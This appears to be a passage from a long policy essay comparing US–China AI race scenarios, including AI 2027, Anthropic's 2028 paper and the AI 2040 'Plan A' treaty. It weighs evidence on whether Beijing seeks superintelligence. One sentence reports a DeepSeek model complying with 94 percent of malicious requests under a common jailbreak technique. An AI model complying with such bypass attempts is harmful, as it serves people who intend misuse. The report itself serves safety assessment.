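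Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because close competition would lead companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When tested with a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models used for comparison. These figures justify a warning about misuse but are weaker evidence about a race, since the American companies in AI 2027 keep racing with a lead of two months and again with a lead of three.

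Anthropic asks Washington for three things:

- tighter controls on chips, foreign datacentres and chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement;
- action against distillation, including a law that makes it clearly illegal and easier sharing of intelligence between American laboratories;
- continued promotion of American AI exports.

Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers, so each measure would help its business. But the measures could still be good policy, and Anthropic also believes that the CCP would use powerful AI for repression, citing the surveillance of Xinjiang. The paper's more serious weakness is that the Chinese government has the same goals in both scenarios and never reacts to American policy. In reality, China could respond to the controls in the first scenario by restricting rare earth exports, putting pressure on Taiwan, or spending more on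 its own chip industry. Anthropic addresses only the last of these, replying that China was already spending heavily on semiconductors before the controls and remains years behind.

### Ding's reply and the speed of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who stresses the diffusion of technology over its invention, responded two weeks later in his newsletter ChinAI with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compares Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and lists seven assumptions. Whether the two scenarios are any guide to policy depends on four of them.

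Ding first questions the timetable. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Now the company writes about 2028, and Ding jokes that AGI is always two years away. It is less clear than he suggests that the forecast has slipped, because Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which would also be true if it arrived in 2027. His more important point is that if AI took ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of export controls would have time to grow. China could build an independent supply of advanced chips, and the supply chain could reorganise in ways that made future controls ineffective.

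Ding also disputes how quickly armies and economies will absorb AI. Anthropic claims that a government can put a new military capability into use in "weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where weapons development cycles have become very short, and notes that reports of AI in drones there are often exaggerated. Electricity took decades to change the balance of military power, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, and much less through spectacular weapons. He found similarly long delays for more than ten other general-purpose technologies.

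Anthropic's near-parity scenario also assumes that China would be better at adopting AI than America. Ding replies that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although Alibaba and other Chinese providers are strong, and that the US military probably leads the world in buying such services from private firms. Cloud use is only a proxy for AI adoption, but a sensible one, since most businesses rent their AI through the cloud. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the importance Anthropic gives to a lead of several months in the models themselves. A national adoption campaign would give China little advantage if powerful models spread into use within weeks. If adoption is slow enough for the campaign to matter, a lead of several months matters less.

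His last major complaint is that Anthropic offers only two futures, democratic or authoritarian AI. He argues that much more would have to happen for China keeping pace in AI to lead to repression spreading around the world, and that similar predictions that the internet would spread democracy turned out wrong. He also doubts that AI will divide into separate American and Chinese systems. The American company Perplexity, for example, lets subscribers use a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

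The best answer to Ding is still that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern by helping to deploy itself. In ChinAI, Ding concedes that recursive self-improvement could make AI different, but he gives a small counterexample. When OpenAI built a product entirely with machine-written code, its three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor output, and they had to redefine their jobs. Ding argues that spreading changes like that through an army will take time. A reader commented under the article that Ding had dismissed the possibility of very rapid improvement, apart from one sentence.

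The reader has a point. For an American company to build the compounding lead over Chinese rivals that Anthropic describes, AI has to transform research inside that company, not spread through the whole economy. The company already has the chips, the staff and strong reasons to change its habits. Ding's history of electrification has little bearing on that step. It is much more relevant to the next one, from better models to national power, which requires ministries, factories and armies to adopt AI. Cyberattack and cyberdefence fall somewhere between, because software can spread quickly. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. It is therefore reasonable to expect a lead in AI to matter early in cyberspace and much later for ships, aircraft and industrial output. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios distinguishes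 between these earlier and later effects.

Ding also questions whether a big lead makes anyone safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues. When teams in the model know only their own capability, extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability and reduce it at high levels. He also notes that stricter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, as Anthropic says it wants to do.

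### AI 2040: a deal in place of a lead

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, all from the AI 2027 team, wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together so that neither has to fear the other cutting corners.

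The group recommends the plan without expecting governments to adopt it, but it claims to predict what would happen if they did. It wrote the plan as a scenario because it thinks most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. Writing such a story is a useful test that few advocates of other policies have attempted. Unlike Aschenbrenner or Anthropic, the group has no fund or AI product that would profit from its advice, though it has a reputation to defend after the success of AI 2027.

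The story begins much like AI 2027. By 2029 a series of alarming new models has convinced the American president that he cannot control events while the race continues, and the United States and China agree to stop developing new ones. The Japanese trade publication ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」* outlines the rest. Most of the world's countries join a consortium by 2030. Over the next five years they let AI improve in stages to the level of top human experts, and by 2035 it does about 85 percent of all work. They hold it at that level until 2039 while researchers learn to train and verify honest systems. From 2040 they relax the limits and allow superintelligence. According to *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

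In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo lists four principles that govern the decade: buying time, publishing all AI research, spreading the technology among many companies and countries, and keeping the process reversible. Publishing the research would let other countries see dangerous work, but it would also help them catch up, so America would give up most of the lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to protect.

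Scott Alexander, who wrote much of AI 2027 and some of AI 2040, explains China's part in the plot in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten. He says that only the Americans are wise, because the plot requires it, and that everyone else follows their own interests, including by cheating. China accepts the deal because it shares American fears about the speed of change, social disruption and perhaps extinction, and because it is losing, so an enforced tie is better for it than defeat.

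Anthropic thus treats China's shortage of chips as an American advantage to extend, while the AI Futures Project treats it as the reason China would sign an agreement. The two positions overlap, since Anthropic also thinks that talks with Beijing go best when America is well ahead. But Anthropic would keep that advantage, whereas the AI Futures Project would trade it for a slowdown, partly because it does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to use it for safety.

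### How each side would catch the other cheating

The agreement has to work between governments that expect each other to break it. Astral Codex Ten describes three steps. First, the two governments take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Then they find the existing chips. Most are in datacentres too large to hide easily, and the governments can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Finally, both countries move their chips to licensed sites, where inspectors from the other side install equipment that monitors what the chips are doing.

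The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 percent and trains the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway phase in which AI rapidly improves itself. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, eventually letting a few scattered machines do what once took a datacentre the size of a city. The consortium therefore has to finish its safety work before hidden projects become dangerous.

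Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, and Alexander thinks the technology is one to two years from being ready. But according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the group itself concedes that many essential systems do not exist and that core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

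Inspection alone would not be enough, because the pause creates a new danger. Software progress stops around 2030, but the world keeps building chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out the consequences from the AI Futures Project's estimates. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. After two tenfold increases, the explosion would run about 25 times faster in 2033, and after four, about 625 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Whoever broke the agreement first might win before anyone else could respond.

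To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its datacentres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If one country detected a breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the other's datacentres. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an existing idea that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

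The mechanism answers Aschenbrenner's objection that a country could break a treaty and win before its rival reacted. It is meant to prevent any country from completing such a secret dash. To succeed, it needs a government to notice a breach quickly, destroy the datacentres just as fast, and actually decide to do it. Forethought doubts all three. A delay of days at either of the first two steps could be too long, because the intelligence explosion might already be over.

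### Would China enforce the deal, or sign it?

Forethought worries most about the decision to enforce Plan A. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but under Plan A the same fear would discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American datacentres, the United States would destroy China's. Beijing would certainly lose much of its economy to prevent a danger it might not believe in. It would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild.

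China has even less incentive to carry out its threat to enforce the treaty because of the chips that would survive. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, so the United States holds 80 percent of these and China 8 percent. After mutual destruction, China would fall from more than half of American compute to a tenth of it, and the United States would regain its old advantage. The threat is therefore much more believable coming from the United States than from China, which is a problem for a plan meant to make each country safe from the other.

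*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted on the GreaterWrong forum, criticises *AI 2040*. Its writer points out that missiles show up on radar, whereas the evidence of a forbidden AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. A government could then pull the trigger by mistake, or for reasons unrelated to AI. China might calculate that America would suffer more from losing its datacentres because it depends on them more.

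Another objection in the same essay is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode from 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi gives way in return for an American ban. Real treaties usually contain rules meant to replace that kind of bargaining. A member of the AI 2040 team replied in the discussion that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through would be better than the status quo. That may be true once the agreement is in force, but it is little help to a government still deciding whether to put its economy within reach of its chief rival.

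China may also see no need to sign. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at about eight months and lists fields where China is ahead, including batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and drones. A rising country with those strengths might not believe that being a few months behind in AI would end its prospects, even if it were true. The AI 2040 team member accepts that China catching up, or failing to see the danger, would significantly undermine the argument for China signing, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. It is persuasive that the weaker side generally has more reason to want a deal, but an agreement needs both governments to sign at once, so each would have to fear AI more than it valued its chance of winning.

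Friedman thinks no terms would satisfy both Washington and Beijing. Washington would refuse to grant the access to research and the time to catch up that would attract Beijing, and Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. He also rejects the group's suggestion that the CCP does not yet appreciate superintelligence and will change its mind once the stakes become obvious. Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one open to foreign inspectors. He adds that Canada and Mongolia would have to accept the risk of an attack on their territory, and that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain over their own parts of the supply chain.

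Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. That is unfair to its account of China, since the plan assumes China will cheat and even works through an example of a covert Chinese programme hidden beneath a hydroelectric dam. The comparison fits the American side better. By design, the president makes only good choices, although he would need companies, Congress, the courts and his successors to go along with them for a decade. A reader's comment under the launch post suggests that a government that believed in superintelligence might simply take over the AI companies, as Aschenbrenner expects. Plan A leaves out this possibility.

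Friedman reports that individual members of the group give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, while Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5 to 20 percent. The difference may reflect a change of mind, since Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate. The plan could be a good recommendation even if it is unlikely to be adopted, so the forecast for what would follow adoption matters more. Friedman reports that the group sees a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A collapse late in that period would be worse than an early one, because there would be far more compute in the world and China would be much closer to the frontier. Forethought, which is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, thinks China could well end up dominant in that case. It would rather begin by limiting the number of chips and let software improve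 slowly, because a government can add chips later but is unlikely to agree to destroy them.

Friedman would start with much less: crisis hotlines, notification of large datacentres, shared tests for particular dangers and limited inspections that either side could end. Kokotajlo has moved some way in this direction. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Anthropic also believes that Chinese laboratories rely on American models, but concludes that America should stop the copying and pull further ahead. In AI 2027, every proposal for a pause fails because the characters think China would use the time to overtake. If Kokotajlo is right, that argument is much weaker than they suppose.

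### China's part in the four scenarios

The four scenarios broadly agree about chips. In AI 2027, American companies have seven times as much compute as China in August 2027. Anthropic's paper gives a ratio of 11 to one with stricter controls, and the stored chips in AI 2040 imply ten to one before the deal. The scenarios differ more about China's intentions.

| Scenario | China's motive | China's ability | Can others trust China? | Policy implied |
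|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Makes an all-out effort once the CCP sees what AGI is worth | Could compete by stealing algorithms and building faster | No. Either side could break a treaty and win quickly | Secure laboratories and a government-led American project |
| AI 2027 (2025) | Joins the race in 2026 for fear of falling behind | Six months behind, then two after a theft | Doubtful. It steals a model, later seeks a treaty, and neither side trusts verification | None formally. The plot supports better security and a slowdown |
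| Anthropic's 2028 paper (2026) | Already wants to lead, for control at home and military power | Strong talent, too few chips, close behind through evasion and copying | Little. It evades controls, though safety talks are possible | Tighter export controls, action on distillation, exports of American AI |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) | Wants to avoid defeat and shares some fears about AI | Behind in 2029, nearly level under the deal | No, so the deal assumes that it cheats | A verified joint slowdown |

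The three scenarios conflict most clearly over China's current attitude. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and the AI 2040 team in 2026 both describe Chinese leaders who have yet to grasp what superintelligence would mean. Anthropic describes leaders who are already "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power. Both descriptions could be true if Beijing wants to lead in AI as an industry and a military tool without believing in superintelligence. But they imply different policies, because a government that has not joined a race to superintelligence can still be provoked into one, or perhaps persuaded to stay out.

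Other organisations have tried to avoid relying on a single assumption about China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (in October 2026) and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, have each published studies with four or more futures. More futures can cover combinations that Anthropic's pair leaves out. In that pair, strict controls always go with a large American lead and lax ones with near-parity. But China might also draw level despite strict controls, through its own chips and research, or stay well behind without them, because American companies have more capital. An official who had considered all four possibilities would ask how much the controls contribute, whereas Anthropic's two scenarios assume an answer. The drawback is that four futures are harder to remember than one, and they seldom have the month-by-month detail that lets a critic find the weak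 step.

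## Does the Chinese state aim at superintelligence?

Each of the four scenarios depends on a claim about what Chinese leaders want. Evidence for or against these claims has to come from the government's plans and spending and from what Chinese companies and scientists do.

Chinese documents contain plenty of evidence that the state wants a leading AI industry, but a government can want that without wanting to build superintelligence. There is also some evidence that the state wants AI systems with general abilities, which it could want without believing that the first country to have them will dominate the rest. The documents contain very little evidence that it expects lasting dominance from a single breakthrough, which is the belief that drives China's leaders in AI 2027.

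### What the national plans ask for

China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI is the AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. Transformer points out that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to get industries to adopt a technology, and its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the initiative fits the practical view of AI that the party held six years earlier. He says party leaders judge a technology by how much it will help them reach their existing goals within about five years.

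The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the state has not committed itself to a particular approach. That is a fair reading, and the wording also sets no deadline or budget. But the plan goes further than the AI+ Initiative did seven months earlier, and ministries and cities that want money for research on general AI can now cite it.

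The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. No country gained lasting dominance by being first with any of these, and their benefits came from wide use, as Ding argues about AI. The comparison therefore suggests that Chinese planners think of AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a decisive weapon, but it doesn't prove it. The American investor Marc Andreessen also puts AI on a par with electricity, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), yet he calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

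The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also less dramatic than the English one. Transformer notes that it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a system with many uses. An official who writes it may mean a machine that can do most intellectual work, or only a versatile model that hospitals and factories can adapt, and translating the term as "AGI" hides this difference.

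### Money and rival ideas of AGI

The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to pursue AGI, but Transformer argues that their companies invest only a fraction of what Western laboratories do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba can pay for research out of its profits, but the national spending totals are also far apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on datacentres to create AGI, whereas Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

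Low spending can reflect modest aims or limited means. Chan attributes the Chinese approach to both Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that a strategy of wide adoption suits China because it has a strong industrial base, plenty of sector-specific data and many moderately skilled workers. With fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to stake everything on ever larger training runs.

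If Ng is right, China's restraint is partly due to its limited resources, and its government might gamble on AGI if chips became plentiful. The investment gap is therefore good evidence that China is not making an all-out attempt at AGI now, but much weaker evidence of what its leaders would do with more compute. JPMorgan Chase describes the two countries as making different bets, the United States on the most advanced models and China increasingly on deployment.

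Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. In Washington and Silicon Valley, the dominant view is that AGI will come from training large language models with more and more compute. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of this approach. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, believe that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. In AI 2027, the decisive progress happens inside datacentres, where AI systems write code and run experiments on their successors. A programme to build robots that learn by handling objects could be very valuable, but it would be a slow way to win the race AI 2027 describes.

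Graham Webster, who studies technology and geopolitics at Stanford University, also sees a cultural difference. He says that Americans tell a heroic story in which one laboratory crosses a frontier and humanity enters a new era, and that most Chinese discussion lacks this "epic, messianic narrative". This is an expert's impression of a large body of writing, so it is hard to check. It also describes public discussion, where Chinese officials have good reasons to sound practical.

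Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, say that most of China's influential policy advisers do not believe AGI is imminent and consider current methods a promising step towards it but probably insufficient. They add that the top leaders have not made AGI a national priority and may not even want it in the form that American companies describe. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese counterpart to the Manhattan Project.

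Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to the research behind the *Transformer* article, so the article should not count as independent confirmation of his view. Sheehan, Chan, Ng and Webster work at four different institutions, which makes their agreement stronger evidence, although the article's writer chose whom to quote.

### The same plans, read as a bid for AGI

Matthew Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, takes the opposite view. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has moved from an implicit aim to an explicit goal of Chinese policy. He traces this shift from the State Council's 2017 plan, through programmes in Beijing and elsewhere from 2020, to the AI+ Initiative.

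Xi Jinping has led two Politburo study sessions on AI. In October 2018 he urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of the field and called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and "win the advantage". Johnson reads the 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI.

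His best argument is that wide adoption and frontier research support each other. Adoption brings the party economic growth and legitimacy, while frontier research gives it control over technology it would otherwise have to obtain abroad. On this view, Beijing can be sincere about putting AI into factories and also want AGI. This is a good reply to the claim that the AI+ Initiative's focus on industry proves the leadership is indifferent to more powerful systems.

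Johnson's argument depends most on the national documents of 2025, but his evidence from them is weaker. He quotes the AI+ Initiative on intelligent agents, scientific foundation models and a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, but none of these passages mentions AGI. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry called for "general large models" alongside models for particular industries. This probably refers to the kind of all-purpose language models that Chinese companies already sell, but Johnson concludes from the meeting that AGI had entered national industrial strategy.

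Johnson writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, but a passage he quotes from the 2017 plan uses the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a reference to mathematical models and theory. If the phrase always means AGI, Beijing had already named AGI as a research topic in 2017. If it sometimes means only general-purpose AI, it may also mean that in Johnson's later examples.

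| Date | Document or meeting | What it asks for | Does it name general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Research on theory, alongside industrial targets | Yes, as one research topic |
| October 2018 | Politburo study session | Breakthroughs at the frontier and control of key technologies | No |
| May 2023 | City of Beijing's measures | Pooled compute, open training data and "new paths toward AGI" | Yes, in the title |
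| April 2025 | Shanghai's innovation notice | Work on embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence | Yes, in the title |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Basic theory, and hardware and software under Chinese control | Not in the passages Johnson quotes |
| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Adoption across the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | No |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Exploration of development paths | Yes, in a brief mention |

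City governments have mentioned general AI more prominently than the national leadership has. Johnson treats the cities as testbeds for the leadership's ambitions, and some of their programmes clearly have central support. For example, the Ministry of Science and Technology helped to found Zhu's institute in Beijing in 2020 and tasked it with building agents with core human cognitive abilities.

Local officials also have their own reasons to adopt a fashionable label. In late 2023, Anhui province co-hosted a general AI competition for more than 300 project teams. Winners who moved their projects to Anhui could qualify for provincial subsidies, some worth millions of dollars. The competition looks as much like a way to attract companies as a step towards superintelligence. Zhu's institute is evidence for both sides, because the state funds an organisation with AGI in its name, but its director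 doubts the technical route on which the race in AI 2027 depends.

### Company ambitions, chips, soldiers and travel

Some Chinese executives talk about superintelligence the way their American rivals do. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the "ultimate goal". Amadori and colleagues also cite a Bloomberg report in which Wu describes AGI as the company's primary objective. These statements show that the idea of superintelligence is not confined to America. They are weaker evidence of the state's aims, since an executive who sells AI has commercial reasons to promise a great deal.

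How much that distinction matters depends on how firmly the party directs the companies. Johnson describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes an industry that looks much less like a single project. Zhipu earns over 60 percent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba gave away its Qwen models to attract cloud customers. Beijing could order such companies to work together, as it does in AI 2027, but their current business models are poor evidence that it has.

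State money for chips is stronger evidence of determination. In 2024 China set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Amadori and colleagues also report that the government has announced it will invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, but the announcement they cite came from the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank. A bank's promise to finance an industry is different from a government budget for one project. The chip fund would make equal sense whether a country wanted superintelligence or a secure supply of processors for phones, cars and missiles.

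The People's Liberation Army uses the word "intelligentization" for building AI into weapons, command and logistics, and China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Chinese commanders plainly expect AI to matter in war. But the programme aims to equip units with systems for particular tasks, most of which need reliable models that soldiers have tested and learned to use. *The Cipher Brief* makes the same point about the American armed forces, arguing that they need certified models suited to the task more than they need the newest one. An army can pursue intelligentization without anyone in it believing that superintelligence would give a decisive strategic advantage.

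Reports that Beijing has told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States are harder to dismiss. According to a Reuters report cited by Amadori and colleagues, officials feared that Americans might press these people for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. A government that saw AI as ordinary industrial software would probably worry less about their travel. But the warning is a modest precaution, and the fear of detention could come from bad relations with Washington rather than from any special view of AGI.

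This evidence strongly supports the claim that China is competing in AI, but only weakly supports the claim that it aims at superintelligence. Beijing wants to lead in AI, control the technology it depends on and use AI in war. Anthropic's scenarios assume little more than that. AI 2027 assumes that Chinese leaders believe small differences in capability will soon decide who rules, and neither Johnson's documents nor the chip funding shows that they believe this.

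### Why plans and speeches settle so little

A government secretly racing to build superintelligence could publish plans very similar to those of a government that was not. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing has a secret superintelligence programme. Suppose also that an economic plan such as AI+ has a 70 percent chance of leaving out AGI if the programme exists and a 90 percent chance if it does not. On learning that the plan leaves out AGI, the observer should lower the estimate from 30 to 25 percent. If local AGI programmes have a 90 percent chance of appearing when there is a secret national programme and a 70 percent chance when there is not, learning of them should raise the estimate back to 30 percent.

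These figures are invented, but they show why a long list of documents can barely change a careful reader's estimate. To change it substantially, a document would have to be much more likely in one case than in the other. A leaked order to give one laboratory most of the country's chips would qualify, unlike a paragraph in a plan for modernising industry.

The same methods work poorly on the United States. A Chinese analyst could read the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, whose opening line puts the country in a race for "global dominance", and infer a state programme to build AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says the plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Washington has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain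 conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes this as a sign that the government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. If American policy is this inconsistent, Chinese speeches about winning the advantage may not reflect a single settled purpose either.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a state's aims than its statements. Rendall and colleagues note that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are so far missing from AI. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and *The Wire China* reports that the government supports this both at home and abroad. If China's leaders expected a model to decide the balance of world power, they would have an obvious reason to stop companies from giving it away. But China gives up less by publishing while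 its models trail the American ones, because a rival gains little military advantage from copying a weaker system. A sudden ban on publication would be a much clearer sign of a change in thinking than another speech.

None of this can rule out a hidden programme, since a state hiding one would also hide the signs of it. But the race the scenarios describe requires an enormous amount of compute, and it is easier to check whether China has pooled its chips than to find out what Xi believes.

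### Ó hÉigeartaigh's "dangerous fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the fullest case that American talk of a race could produce one. His essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* circulated in 2025 and appeared as a book chapter in 2026. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a contest between the two countries "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He argues that a race needs at least two participants, and he finds influential people describing AI development as a race only in the United States. He accepts that a race to AGI exists, but says it is mostly between American companies.

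He disputes the claim that China is already competing for a permanent lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this claim is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not claim that superintelligence is impossible, and he thinks it plausible that a lead in AI could at some stage become permanent.

"Fiction" is too strong a word for the broader rivalry. In 2017, Beijing set out to lead the world in AI, as Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, and in 2018 Xi was talking about global technological competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is stronger against the narrower claim that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. Wu's remarks count against the idea that Chinese people never speak in these terms, but they concern a company's ambition rather than a national contest for dominance.

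Ó hÉigeartaigh also points out that officials who believe in superintelligence and officials who find it fantastical can support some of the same policies, such as chip subsidies and export controls, because a government has ordinary reasons to stay ahead in an important technology. Outside observers, including the rival government, therefore cannot tell from the policy alone which belief produced it. He considers this dangerous in itself, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if each side's leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

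### How the story could make itself true

In a self-fulfilling race, American officials would come to believe that China is racing to superintelligence, so they would restrict its access to chips and announce that the United States must dominate the technology. Chinese leaders, who had been thinking mainly about industry, would conclude that Washington must know something about AGI or means to hold China back permanently. They would respond with a concentrated programme of their own, which Americans would take as proof that they had been right.

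Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. Some evidence supports parts of this process. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying chips to China speeds up its search for domestic alternatives. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for the 2025 World AI Conference when the Trump administration published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

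The Shanghai anecdote is the most relevant of these because it describes how American words, rather than American sanctions, affected a domestic argument, but it is one remark from one meeting. The accounts by Rhodium Group and Asia Society concern a struggle over chips, in which China would have good reason to seek its own supply even if nobody had mentioned AGI. The Biden administration's controls may well have strengthened a policy of self-reliance, but they did not create it, since the 2017 plan had already listed China's weakness in high-end chips as a problem five years earlier.

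Better evidence would first have to show that Chinese leaders adopted superintelligence as a goal after American talk of a race had reached them, and sooner than progress in the technology could explain. The Politburo session of April 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. In January of that year Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war". DeepSeek released R1 in the same week. When Xi called for China to win the advantage three months later, he could have been responding to American hostility, Chinese success or both, or the session could have been scheduled for unrelated reasons.

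The reasons that Chinese officials gave each other would be more revealing. The case for influence would be strong if internal papers cited American scenarios or adopted ideas missing from older Chinese plans, such as an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage. A change in the type of policy would also be evidence. Any country under sanctions might spend more on chip factories, but an order to keep model weights secret and give the best chips to one project would suggest that leaders had accepted the American idea of a race. If Chinese policy changed in the same way in other technologies that the United States restricts, the restrictions would explain the change better than the story about AGI.

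The opposite theory, that Beijing planned a race all along, can also be tested. If it is true, China should have adopted AGI-specific measures before the loud American talk began, and American restraint should not affect them. Zhu's institute dates from 2020, which gives this theory some support, but a research institute is a small commitment for a state that expects the race to decide who dominates the world.

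### A change of mind after Claude Mythos Preview?

Most of the evidence against a Chinese race concerns the present, but AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* require only that China's leadership change its mind later. Both depend on whether the leadership could do so quickly and would then have the chips and researchers to act. Johnson's evidence is more useful for judging this than for proving present intent, because state computing centres, university partnerships and a funded community of AGI researchers would all help a leadership that decided to race later.

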